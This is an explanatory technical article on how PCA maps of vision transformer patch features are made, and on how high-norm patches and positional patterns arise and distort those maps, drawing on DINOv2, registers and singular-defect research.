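# High-norm patches and positional patterns in PCA maps of vision transformer features

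## How is a PCA map of patch features made?

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a grid of small square patches. For each patch it outputs one vector, usually several hundred numbers long, called the patch feature (many papers say patch token). That is too many numbers to read by eye, so researchers often compress each patch feature to three numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The three numbers become the red, green and blue values of one cell in a picture, the PCA map. In a good map, a dog stands out from the grass behind it, and its head, body and legs have different shades, although nobody trained the network to outline dogs. Lightly's *Visualizing ViT Patch Features with PCA*, a tutorial from a computer-vision software company, recommends these maps as a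 first check on a new model because they take seconds to make and need no labelled data.

Some of what appears in PCA maps has little to do with what the patches show. A few patches, called high-norm patches, may have feature vectors far longer than the rest. Positional patterns, such as left-to-right gradients, grids and bands along the edges, recur in the same place whatever the image contains. To tell either from an object, readers need to know something about where patch features come from and what PCA does to them.

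### From image to patch features

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, set out the design that later models largely follow. Take an image $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide. The network cuts it into non-overlapping squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. An image 224 pixels on a side with 14-pixel patches yields a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 patches. A learned linear map $E$ turns the pixel values $x_i$ of each patch into a vector of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is 768 for the "Base" model size and 1,024 for "Large". One extra vector, the [CLS] token, joins the sequence. It belongs to no patch, and its output represents the whole image. The network then adds a positional encoding $E_{pos}$, the signal that marks where each patch lies:

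$$z_0 = [x_{cls};\; x_1E;\; \dots;\; x_NE] + E_{pos}$$

A stack of layers follows, 12 of them in the Base size. Each layer has an attention step (MSA) and a small feed-forward network (MLP), and adds the result of each to its input:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN stands for layer normalisation, or LayerNorm. It takes one token's vector, subtracts the mean of its $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and offset to each entry. (An entry's place in the vector is a channel, so a patch feature has $d$ channels.)

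Attention is the step in which patches exchange information. From every token the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and each token receives the weighted average of all the values:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(qk^\top/\sqrt{d_h}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SA}(z) = Av$$

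Here $d_h$ is the length of a query. Every layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The patch features are the vectors that leave the last layer, excluding the one for the [CLS] token. Each still corresponds to one square of the grid, but it also contains information from other squares. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads already average over most of the image in the lowest layers.

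### Three kinds of positional encoding

Attention by itself doesn't use the order of the patches. Shuffling them puts the outputs in the same shuffled order without changing their values, so information about position has to be added separately.

A learned encoding is a table with one trainable vector per grid position. The network adds these vectors once, at the input. The table starts out with no information about rows and columns. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, neighbouring positions had similar vectors, as did positions in the same row or column. For larger images, they interpolated the table to the new grid. They also tried encodings with two-dimensional coordinates built in and saw no significant gain.

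Rotary encoding (RoPE) works inside every attention layer. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with some pairs rotating faster than others. If a query turns by $m\theta$ and a key by $n\theta$, their dot product depends on position only through the difference $m-n$, so the attention score reflects how far apart the two patches are. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large model from Meta, uses a variant in which patch coordinates run from −1 to 1 across the image. During training, these coordinates are rescaled by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 to make the model robust to changes in resolution and aspect ratio.

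ALiBi, short for attention with linear biases, leaves queries and keys alone and lowers each attention score in proportion to distance:

$$\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(q_i \cdot k_j - m \cdot \mathrm{dist}(i,j)\big)$$

The slope $m$ can differ between heads, and a steep slope confines a head to nearby patches. ALiBi comes from language models. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) added it to the already trained DINOv2 and DINOv3 to try to reduce positional patterns. They measured straight-line distance between patches and wrapped the grid's edges around so that no patch sits at a border.

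### Six models and their training objectives

Most of the evidence on high-norm patches and positional patterns comes from six models. They share the same basic architecture and differ mainly in their training objectives.

- DINO trains a student network so that its [CLS] output for one crop of an image matches the output that a teacher network, a running average of the student, gives for another crop.
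- DINOv2 keeps this image-level loss and, as Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, describe, adds a patch-level loss (iBOT), which hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output at those places.
- DINOv3 uses both losses and adds Gram anchoring, a late training phase that holds the similarities between an image's patch features close to those of an earlier version of the model, because long training had degraded them.
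- MAE, the masked autoencoder, hides patches and learns to reconstruct their pixels.
- CLIP learns to match whole images with their captions.
- DeiT-III learns to predict class labels that people have assigned to images.

DINO, CLIP and DeiT-III have no loss on individual patch features, which are by-products of learning a good output for the whole image. DINOv3 uses rotary position encoding, while the other five models add position information at the input.

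### From patch features to colours

Stack the $N$ patch features of an image as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. In the Lightly tutorial the image is 768 pixels on a side and the patches 16, so $X$ has 48 × 48 = 2,304 rows and 768 columns. Compute the average patch feature $\mu$ and subtract it from every row:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i, \qquad \tilde X = X - \mathbf{1}\mu^\top$$

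where $x_i$ now stands for the feature of patch $i$. Subtraction removes what all patches have in common and leaves the differences between them. Next, take the singular value decomposition:

$$\tilde X = U S V^\top$$

The columns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ of $V$ are perpendicular directions in feature space, each of length one, and the diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. Along $v_1$ the patches spread more than along any other direction. Along $v_2$ they spread most among the directions perpendicular to $v_1$, and so on down. The coordinate of patch $i$ on component $k$ is its score:

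$$t_{ik} = (x_i - \mu)\cdot v_k, \qquad k = 1, 2, 3$$

The share of the total variance that falls on component $k$ is

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

The denominator equals the sum of the squared entries of $\tilde X$, so it can be computed without the full list of singular values. This is useful because plotting code such as Lightly's computes only the first three directions. The sum $\rho_1+\rho_2+\rho_3$ is the fraction of the variation that the map shows. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports that the spectrum of DINO features has a few strong components and a long tail of weak ones. Something in the tail is missing from the map but may still be present in the features, as Pawlowsky and colleagues note about their own figures.

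To obtain colours, choose a low end $a_k$ and a high end $b_k$ for each component, rescale, and cut off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$c_{ik} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{t_{ik}-a_k}{b_k-a_k},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Reshaping the three columns of $c$ to the patch grid gives the red, green and blue channels of an image with one pixel per patch. Lightly's code enlarges this image by bilinear interpolation, so any smooth contour finer than a patch comes from the interpolation.

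Rescaling each component separately also hides how much of the variance each one explains. If the first component explains 40 per cent of the variance and the third 4 per cent, the scores on the first have a standard deviation about three times as large. In the map, however, each component fills the full range of its colour channel, so a vivid blue region may reflect only a small difference between patch features.

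### Choices that change the picture

The recipe leaves a good deal open, and published maps differ in ways that their captions do not always mention.

Features can be taken before or after the final LayerNorm. Siméoni and colleagues found that a handful of channels in their 7-billion-parameter model had exceptionally large values, which were consistent across patches and images and largest at the output layer. The final LayerNorm had learned to scale these channels down, and they recommend applying it. A value that is identical in every patch does not affect a PCA, since subtracting the mean removes it, but even modest relative variation in a very large channel can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones. LayerNorm also makes the patches' feature vectors more similar in length, though its learned gains keep the lengths from being equal. But Siméoni and colleagues found that applying the final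 LayerNorm to features from earlier layers hurt performance on some tasks. Some models also did badly with it in their keypoint-matching tests, so they ran every model both ways and kept the better score.

Some maps show attention keys instead of output features. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, colour the keys of their vision transformers, citing earlier work in which keys gave less noisy spatial structure than queries. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* (2023) also uses keys, taken from DINOv2. The practice goes back to the original DINO, whose last-layer keys gave the best results for finding objects without labels. Siméoni and colleagues note that this advantage does not reliably extend to other models, and they use outputs throughout. Keys and outputs are different vectors, so a flaw in a map of one may not appear in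 a map of the other.

A PCA map also depends on which patches are used to fit it. Pawlowsky and colleagues fit most of their maps to one image at a time, so each image gets the three directions along which its own patch features vary most. Oquab and colleagues pool patches from three images of the same category, so that a wing can take the same colour in all of them. *vividRGB* (2026), which compares photographs under different treatments, estimates one mean and one set of directions from a balanced sample of all conditions and reuses them. The choice of patches matters even within a single photograph. In one example from *DINO-Tok*, channel 755 dominated the first component for crops that kept a ruler and its surroundings, channel 616 for a crop around an eye, and channel 219 for a crop of a finger.

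Each of the $d$ channels can be divided by its standard deviation before the PCA, so that low-variance channels get the same weight as high-variance ones. This can make positional patterns fade from the map while they remain in the features. Whitening instead rescales the component scores to equal variance after the PCA. It matters for clustering, which depends on distances between scores, but makes no difference to a colour map that rescales each component anyway. Omitting the mean subtraction is a more drastic change. The formulas in Yu and colleagues omit it and, computed literally, give a first direction that points roughly at the average patch feature whenever that average has a large norm compared with the spread around it.

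The ends of the colour range, $a_k$ and $b_k$, can be the minimum and maximum scores or a pair of percentiles. If they are the minimum and maximum, a single high-norm patch can stretch the range so much that the rest of the picture looks nearly uniform. Lightly uses the 1st and 99th percentiles for this reason, which saturates about 23 of the 2,304 patches in its grid at each end of each channel.

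The best-known maps, those of DINOv2, use two PCA fits. Oquab and colleagues first run a PCA and keep only the patches with a positive score on the first component, which turned out to separate the main object from the background. They then fit a second PCA to the remaining patches and use its three components for colour. The background is therefore blank because its patches were removed, and the colours show variation only within the object. The threshold is a convention. The average patch has a score of zero, so the boundary shifts with the proportion of object to background in the sample. Yu and colleagues cut at one half. *Oh-A-DINO* (2025) cuts at the median, which always keeps half of the pooled patches, however small the objects are. In another figure, Yu and colleagues keep the background, show the first component in grey and use the second, third and fourth for colour.

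### Why signs and colours are arbitrary

If $v_k$ is a principal direction, so is $-v_k$, and which one appears depends on the software. Switching between them flips the sign of every score on that component but leaves the decomposition exact and the variance share unchanged. In the map, the flip replaces $c_{ik}$ with $1-c_{ik}$, so strongly red patches lose their red and patches with little red become strongly red. The flip also affects the foreground cut, because positive scores may mark the background. *Neural Semantic Surface Maps* resolves this ambiguity by taking the side of the first component that agrees with the model's last-layer attention.

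The assignment of components to colours is also a convention. There are eight ways to choose the three signs and six ways to assign the three colours, so one fit can produce 48 pictures. Siméoni and colleagues tried all of them for their comparison of models and printed the "visually most compelling one". All 48 contain the same information, with the same distance between any two patches in red-green-blue coordinates. But some look better than others, so a reader who judges a model by how crisp its map looks is partly judging that selection.

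Separate fits differ in more than signs and colour order, because each fit has its own mean and its own directions. When two singular values are nearly equal, a slight change in the image can swap the two components or blend them. If a dog's head is green in one map and a car's wheel is green in another, the shared colour is not evidence that heads and wheels are similar. A joint fit makes the colours comparable, but only within one model. Channel 12 of DINOv2 has no relation to channel 12 of CLIP, so maps from the two models can be compared only by where the boundaries fall and how much speckle there is.

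## What are the high-norm patches, and what do they contain?

Some of the speckle in a PCA map comes from high-norm patches, which are patches with very long output vectors. Researchers noticed them because LOST, a method that finds objects in photographs without labels, worked well on the features of DINO but poorly on those of DINOv2, even though DINOv2's features did well at segmentation and depth estimation. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) investigated why in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. In DINOv2's attention maps, which plot how much weight the [CLS] token gives each patch, they found isolated spikes, often in empty parts of the background. DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, had similar spikes, but DINO had none. In the largest DINOv2 model, the spikes fell on high-norm patches.

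### Where and when they appear

The norm of a patch feature is its length, $\|x\| = \sqrt{\sum_j x_j^2}$. Darcet and colleagues measured it at the output of DINOv2 ViT-g, the 40-layer "giant" version, before the final LayerNorm. Most patches had norms between 0 and 100, and a small group had much higher norms. The two groups were distinct enough for them to set a cutoff by hand at 150. Of all patches, 2.37 per cent exceeded it, or about six per image on a 16 by 16 grid.

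In ViT-g, the high-norm vectors separate from the rest around layer 15, and they appear only after about a third of training. Darcet and colleagues compared six sizes of DINOv2 (Tiny, Small, Base, Large, Huge and giant) and found high-norm vectors only in the three largest. OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, however, already had them at the Base size. Darcet and colleagues could not determine which aspects of training produce these vectors.

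*Vision Transformers Need Registers* measures the cosine similarity between each patch and its four neighbours just after the linear map that turns pixels into vectors, at the start of the network. Patches that later become high-norm are unusually similar to their neighbours at this point. They tend to come from sky, walls and other uniform areas, where a patch adds little to what its neighbours already contain.

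High-norm patches were more common near the border of the image than in the centre, which Darcet and colleagues attributed to photographers placing their subject in the middle. In the released DINOv2 model, the patches also formed vertical stripes, and at some grid positions more than 20 per cent of patches had a high norm. Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to the training code, which shrank the table of position vectors from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7 without antialiasing, so some columns of the table received larger updates than others. When they trained with antialiasing, the stripes disappeared, but high-norm patches were still more common near the border.

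### What the probes found

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict one kind of information from frozen features. Darcet and colleagues used two probes for local information and one for information about the whole image.

One probe predicted each patch's position in the grid. The network receives this information at the input, so failure suggests that later processing has lost or obscured it. The probe predicted the exact position for 41.7 per cent of normal patches and 22.8 per cent of high-norm patches, with average errors of 0.79 and 5.09 respectively. Another probe reconstructed the patch's pixels, with an error of 18.38 for normal patches and 25.23 for high-norm ones.

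Both results suggest a partial loss of local information. Guessing would find the right position on a 16 by 16 grid 0.4 per cent of the time, far below the 22.8 per cent achieved for high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues describe one model per task, scored separately on the two groups. If that model was fitted to all patches together, about 98 per cent of its training examples were normal, so a poor score on high-norm patches could partly mean that they hold the same information in a different form.

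The third probe was a classifier trained to identify the content of a whole image from the feature of one patch alone. The patch was picked at random from either the high-norm or the normal patches in each image. The experiment covered 14 datasets, and the table gives the accuracy in per cent for six of them, with the [CLS] token for comparison.

| Dataset | [CLS] token | High-norm patch | Normal patch |
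|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday classes) | 86.0 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Aircraft (types of aircraft) | 87.3 | 79.1 | 17.1 |
| Cars (models of car) | 91.5 | 85.2 | 10.8 |
| CUB (species of bird) | 91.3 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 96.9 | 94.1 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 broad classes) | 99.4 | 99.3 | 97.1 |

On the Aircraft dataset, a classifier can identify the type of aircraft from a single high-norm patch almost as well as from the [CLS] token. These patches usually lie in areas such as empty sky, which contain no clues to the aircraft's type, so the information must have come from other patches through attention.

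On ImageNet the difference is only 3.2 points, because normal patches also do well. A classifier given one randomly chosen normal patch, which may show grass or a tablecloth, picks the right class out of 1,000 about two times in three. So normal patches also contain information about the whole image, at least about its broad category. High-norm patches differ mainly in containing more information about finer distinctions, such as the model of a car. The ImageNet gap also varies between studies. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) reports a similar test on DINOv2 ViT-L, with an accuracy of 84.5 per cent from a high-norm patch, 73.3 per cent from the patch at the centre of the image and 85.6 per cent from the [CLS] token.

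### The hypothesis of reused patches

Based on these findings, Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, well-trained networks learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to "store, process and retrieve global information". An image has hundreds of patch tokens, and many of those in a clear sky are interchangeable, so the network can overwrite a few with little loss of information and use them as working space. They therefore train the network with a few extra tokens, called registers, so that it doesn't need to use patch tokens this way.

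The classification probe directly supports the hypothesis that high-norm patches store global information. The comparison with neighbours supports the claim about redundancy, but only as a tendency, because most of the near-identical patches in a large sky keep ordinary norms. The two local probes support the claim that these patches lose local information, with the reservations above.

"Process and retrieve" is a claim about how the network uses the high-norm vectors, which a probe cannot establish. A probe shows what information can be extracted from a vector, but the network may never use that information. Testing for use requires changing the vectors and measuring the effect downstream. Jiang and colleagues did this in OpenCLIP, where fewer than ten neurons drive the outliers. Silencing those neurons lowered zero-shot ImageNet accuracy by about 20 per cent. The network therefore depends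 on the high-norm vectors, but the experiment doesn't show whether it depends on the information they contain about the particular image.

### SINDER: a direction set by the weights

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024), in *SINDER*, studied the same DINOv2 giant model and concluded almost the opposite, that high-norm patches contain almost no information about the image, local or global. On 500 ImageNet images, these patches had a mean norm of 434.0, against 57.6 for normal patches, and they pointed in nearly the same direction. Two high-norm patches of the same image were on average 3.1 degrees apart, compared with 72.8 degrees for any two patches of the same image. The direction also hardly changed between images. When Wang and colleagues averaged the high-norm patches of each image, the averages were only 5.5 degrees apart. They asked whether this shared direction could be computed from the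 network's weights alone.

The idea comes from the power method in linear algebra. If you repeatedly multiply almost any vector by the same matrix, it turns towards the matrix's leading eigenvector, and it keeps growing if the corresponding eigenvalue is larger than one. A vision transformer also applies a series of operations to each token, so something similar might happen there. But these operations are nonlinear and differ from layer to layer, so each layer first needs a linear approximation.

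To get one, Wang and colleagues imagined an input of just one token, $x$. With one token, the softmax in the attention step has a single weight, equal to 1, and what remains is multiplication by the value and output matrices. LayerNorm is also linear if one ignores the division by the standard deviation. The attention step then becomes a matrix plus a constant:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(x) \approx Ax + b$$

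The feed-forward step contains a genuine non-linearity. They fed its non-linear part 100,000 random inputs and used least squares to find the matrix that best reproduced the outputs, which gave

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx Cx + d$$

Each step adds its result to its input, so a whole layer multiplies the token by

$$E = (I + C)(I + A)$$

and the layers from 0 to $i$ together multiply it by

$$G_i = E_i E_{i-1} \cdots E_0$$

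Next comes a singular value decomposition, this time of the weights and not of the patch features as in PCA:

$$G_i = \sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top, \qquad G_i x = \sum_k \sigma_k (v_k \cdot x)\, u_k$$

The output is a sum of fixed directions $u_k$, and the input determines only their coefficients. If $\sigma_1$ is much larger than the other singular values, the first term outweighs the rest for almost any input, and the output points roughly along $u_1$, the leading left singular vector, which depends only on the weights. Wang and colleagues used $u_1$ to predict the direction of the high-norm patches at layer $i$, and so called these patches "singular defects".

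To check the prediction, they measured the average direction of the high-norm patches at each layer from 15 onwards. After layer 19, the directions predicted from individual attention steps were within 40 degrees of this average. With the layers combined in $G_i$, the predicted and measured directions were very close after layer 20. A random control direction did not single out the high-norm patches. They also capped the singular values of every linear layer. Lowering the cap from 2.0 to 1.3 reduced both the number of high-norm patches and their norms, but too low a cap also damaged the rest of the feature map. Large singular values therefore probably help cause the high norms, although the intervention was blunt.

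The argument explains the direction much better than it explains which patches end up along it. The matrices $G_i$ are the same for every patch, yet about 98 per cent of patches do not end up along $u_1$. Which ones do must depend on their starting vectors and on what they receive from other patches, and the one-token assumption leaves out that exchange. The same researchers later studied long vectors in language models, where they could identify a trigger. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2025) reports that a token's norm rises sharply at one particular layer if its vector has a large component along a specific input direction of that layer's feed-forward step. In DINOv2, the norm instead grows gradually over many layers, and the direction changes from layer to layer. The researchers also warn that directions accumulated over many layers,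 such as those from $G_i$, can mislead about what any single layer contributes.

### Can nearly identical vectors hold different information?

Darcet and colleagues could identify an aircraft's type from one high-norm patch, while Wang and colleagues found these patches nearly identical in every image. These findings can both be true because the patch vectors are so long that even a small angle between them produces a sizeable difference. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length $2 \times 434 \times \sin(2.75^\circ) \approx 42$, compared with a length of about 58 for a normal patch feature. The difference is small relative to what the vectors share, but large enough to hold a good deal of information.

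To see why a probe can find it, write a high-norm feature as $x = c + r$, where $c$ is the large part common to all images and $r$ the remainder. A linear probe computes

$$w \cdot x + b = w \cdot r + (w \cdot c + b)$$

The bracket is the same for every image, so training can adjust $b$ to cancel it, and the probe works on $r$. Cosine similarity has no such adjustment, and $c$ dominates it.

Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, offered a similar explanation for the disagreement and supported it with measurements. They used the giant model trained with registers, where the register tokens have the high norms instead of the patches. In the layer before the last, the register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, which would normally count as identical. But a few channels with extreme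 values accounted for nearly all of that similarity. The LayerNorm at the start of the next attention step scales those channels down, so the network can use the others. These measurements are of registers, so applying them to patches assumes that registers do the same job as high-norm patches.

Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, also found image-specific content in registers. They predicted the mean colour of an image from the average of its patch features and explained 73.5 per cent of the variance. Adding the four registers raised this to 82.0 per cent. An image decoder given only the registers recovered some of the colour and texture but lost much of the objects and layout.

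But the network may not need this content. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose that the long vectors act as constants, like the fixed offset in a linear equation. In the Large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, they found that fewer than four activations per image were vastly larger than all others. These activations appeared in the same channels every time, though in different patches, and their values hardly varied over 1,000 images. MAE had nothing comparable, though one of its channels was uniformly large in all patches. Setting the two largest activations in CLIP to zero sharply reduced zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but setting them to their average values barely changed it. In the giant DINOv2 with registers, Sun and colleagues replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images, and accuracy stayed at 87.0 per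 cent.

That last result limits what one can conclude from the probes. If classification required the registers' information about the individual image, replacing that information with an average should have hurt performance. Yet Lappe and Giese found that in the giant model the final attention step builds the [CLS] output mostly from registers, and that a classifier did poorly when this step could draw only on patches. The same information may reach the output by several routes, so that the network normally uses the registers but can do without them. Sun and colleagues tested only classification, and fixed registers might well do more harm in a task that depends on colour or lighting.

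### What the 2026 reassessment confirmed

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the diagnosis on DINOv2's giant model and extended it to other models, including Swin and PVT, two hierarchical transformers that merge patches into coarser grids at later stages. They defined outliers as the 2 per cent of patches with the largest norms in each model. The table gives their probe accuracies in per cent. "Classification" again means predicting an ImageNet class from one patch.

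| Model | Position, normal | Position, outlier | Classification, normal | Classification, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 giant | 45.48 | 7.60 | 50.04 | 68.33 |
| DINOv2 Small | 28.05 | 19.18 | 55.61 | 57.00 |
| DeiT-III Medium | 7.53 | 7.05 | 69.18 | 78.96 |
| OpenCLIP Base | 6.76 | 8.19 | 59.22 | 69.48 |
| Swin Small | 19.44 | 13.38 | 74.12 | 76.16 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.84 | 100.00 | 69.29 | 63.54 |

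The original findings hold for the giant DINOv2, and the differences are larger. Outliers lose most of their positional information, and their pixel reconstruction error is nearly three times that of normal patches. Image classification is 18 points more accurate from outliers than from normal patches, while Darcet and colleagues found a difference of three points. Outliers are also about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to lie in areas with little information.

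The claim about global information also holds for DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, where outliers beat normal patches by about ten points. The evidence that outliers lose positional information is weaker in these models. Baxevanakis and colleagues write that outliers do worse here too, but in OpenCLIP Base the exact position is predicted correctly slightly more often from outliers than from normal patches, and in DeiT-III the two groups are nearly equal. Normal patches in both models hold little positional information, so outliers had little to lose. Pixel reconstruction is clearly worse for outliers in both models.

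The reassessment also weakens the link between high-norm patches and model size. OpenCLIP Base has at least as many high-norm patches as the much larger OpenCLIP Huge, and even DeiT-III Small has some. In DINOv2 Large, some spikes in the attention maps fall on patches with ordinary norms rather than high-norm ones.

The hierarchical models don't follow this pattern. Swin's outliers reconstruct their own pixels better than normal patches do. PVT's outliers are worse than normal patches for classification, but a probe predicts their position perfectly, which Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute to PVT's convolutions. The small size of PVT's final grid may be a simpler explanation. The grid is 7 by 7, so the 2 per cent of patches with the highest norms amounts to one patch. If that patch is always in the same cell, a probe can predict its position without reading any positional information.

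Defining outliers by percentage is risky because it always selects some patches, even in a model with no separate high-norm group. In the DINOv2 Small row, the top 2 per cent classify images hardly better than the rest. The same problem affects *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026), which analysed the top 2.37 per cent of patches in layer 8 of DINOv2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector by a few active components. These components responded mostly to texture and background, and removing the five most active changed the model's patch features by only 0.31 per cent in cosine similarity. These results don't contradict the probes or the hypothesis, because these were probably just the highest-norm patches in an ordinary population.

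A fixed cutoff does not transfer between models. In DeiT-III Small, most patches have norms between 200 and 900, so nearly all of them would be high-norm under Darcet's cutoff of 150. Plotting the norms first and looking for a separate group is safer. OpenCLIP Base has such a group, but DeiT-III Small has only a long tail, and DINOv2 Base has a single narrow peak.

### Is the high norm the cause or a symptom?

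Baxevanakis and colleagues leave open why the norms grow. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the high norm is a late symptom of a more general behavior, which they call lazy aggregation. A training objective that scores only the whole image does not indicate where the object is. Most patches are background, and attention lets them absorb information from anywhere in the image, so the network can easily build its summary from them.

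To test this, Shi and colleagues compared each patch feature with the [CLS] output and checked how often the most similar patch lay inside the box drawn around the object. It did so in 68.4 per cent of images for a convolutional network trained on labels, but in 42.7 per cent for a vision transformer. Adding registers removed the high norms but left the score almost unchanged at 41.5 per cent. DINO, which has no high-norm patches, scored 45.3 per cent. The bias was present from the beginning of training, whereas the high norms in DINOv2 appear only after a third of training. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the score rose from 50.1 to 59.8 per cent, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent.

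Shi and colleagues' results fit the ImageNet probe, which could also predict an image's class from ordinary patches. They are good evidence that global information spreads into the background whether or not norms are high, but they don't fully explain the high norms. The main experiments use models trained on image-level objectives, while DINOv2, the source of most of the evidence on high-norm patches, also has a patch-level loss that encourages it to keep local information. And if nearly all vision transformers store global information in the background, something else must determine why only some models develop high-norm patches, and only a few in each image.

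## What does a high-norm patch do to a PCA map?

PCA ranks directions by variance, which grows with the square of distance from the mean. A patch feature with seven times the norm of its neighbours can therefore count about fifty times as much in the fit. A handful of such patches can determine the first principal component, leaving two colour channels for all other variation. They can also stretch the colour scale so much that the other patches look nearly alike. The severity of these effects depends largely on whether the features went through the final LayerNorm before the PCA.

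### How a fortieth of the patches can take the first component

Suppose a share $p$ of an image's patches is high-norm, with mean feature $m_1$, and the rest have mean feature $m_0$. Call the difference $\delta = m_1 - m_0$. The covariance matrix of all the patches then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Sigma = W + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top, \qquad W = (1-p)\Sigma_0 + p\,\Sigma_1$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ are the covariances within the normal and high-norm groups. The other term comes from the gap between the group means. The overall mean is $m_0 + p\delta$, so the high-norm mean is $(1-p)\delta$ away from it and the normal mean is $p\delta$ away. Weighting the squared distances by each group's share of the patches gives $[p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2]\|\delta\|^2 = p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2$. The gap adds this much variance along $\delta$ and none in the directions perpendicular to it.

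Published averages for the giant DINOv2 give a sense of scale: the 2.37 per cent share of high-norm patches from Darcet and colleagues, and the mean norms of 434.0 and 57.6 from Wang and colleagues. The two papers used different images, so combining their figures yields an illustration and not a measurement. With $\|\delta\|$ near 434, the gap contributes

$$0.0237 \times 0.9763 \times 434^2 \approx 4{,}360$$

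The variance of the normal patches, summed over all directions, cannot exceed their mean squared length, which is roughly $57.6^2 \approx 3{,}320$, or 3,240 after weighting by their share of the patches. So the high-norm patches, a fortieth of the total, add more variance along one direction than the normal patches have in all directions combined.

The approximate inputs have little effect on this result. The length of $\delta$ depends on the direction of the average normal patch, but it cannot be less than $434 - 57.6 \approx 376$, and even then the gap contributes about 3,280. The mean squared length is somewhat higher than the square of the mean length, which raises the ceiling of 3,240 a little. But subtracting the mean lowers the variance, and Wang and colleagues' average angle of 72.8 degrees between patches suggests the reduction is about 30 per cent.

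To take the first component, the gap only has to beat the strongest single direction within the groups. If that direction has variance $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is less than half of the gap's contribution, the angle $\theta$ between the first component and $\delta$ satisfies

$$\sin 2\theta \le \frac{\lambda}{p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2}$$

If the strongest direction accounts for 30 per cent of the normal patches' variance, $\lambda$ is about 970 and $\theta$ is at most 6.4 degrees. The first component then mostly reflects whether a patch is high-norm.

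On a 16 by 16 grid, one high-norm patch contributes about 730, too little to overtake a content direction of 970, but two contribute about 1,460. On a 48 by 48 grid, one contributes only about 80, because the contribution depends on the share of patches that are high-norm, not their number.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related result for language models, where the first token often has an enormous norm. Let $M$ be that token's squared length, $R$ the summed squared lengths of the other tokens, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the others align with it. The largest singular value of the token matrix then satisfies

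$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

They do not subtract the mean, but subtracting it changes $M$ little when only one vector among hundreds is long. They also tested the cause in the language model LLaMA3 8B by removing the feed-forward output that makes the first token long. The entropy of the singular values then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, so one direction no longer dominated. First tokens in their models can be thousands of times longer than the rest. In DINOv2, the ratio for high-norm patches is about 7.5, so it usually takes several of them to dominate a map.

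A much weaker group can still show up as its own component. For features that are otherwise pure noise, *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) gives the condition as $a^2 > \sigma^2\sqrt{c}$, where $a$ is the strength of the added direction, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance and $c$ the ratio of tokens to channels. In a photograph, the group competes with content that is far more structured than noise, so meeting this condition does not guarantee a place among the first three components.

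### What happens to the colours

Next, each component has to fit into a colour channel. Suppose one patch has a score of 434 on the first component and all the others lie between −30 and 30. With minimum-to-maximum scaling, the channel covers a range of 464, and the other patches occupy 60 of it, or 13 per cent. In an 8-bit image they share about 33 of the 256 shades, so the channel looks flat except for one saturated patch.

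Percentile clipping, as in Lightly's code, can restore the contrast, but only if high-norm patches are rare enough. If 2.37 per cent of patches were high-norm, Lightly's grid would contain about 55 of them, more than twice the number of patches above the 99th percentile. The clipping threshold would then be a high-norm patch's value, so the channel would stay flat. Clipping at the 97th percentile would work in this case.

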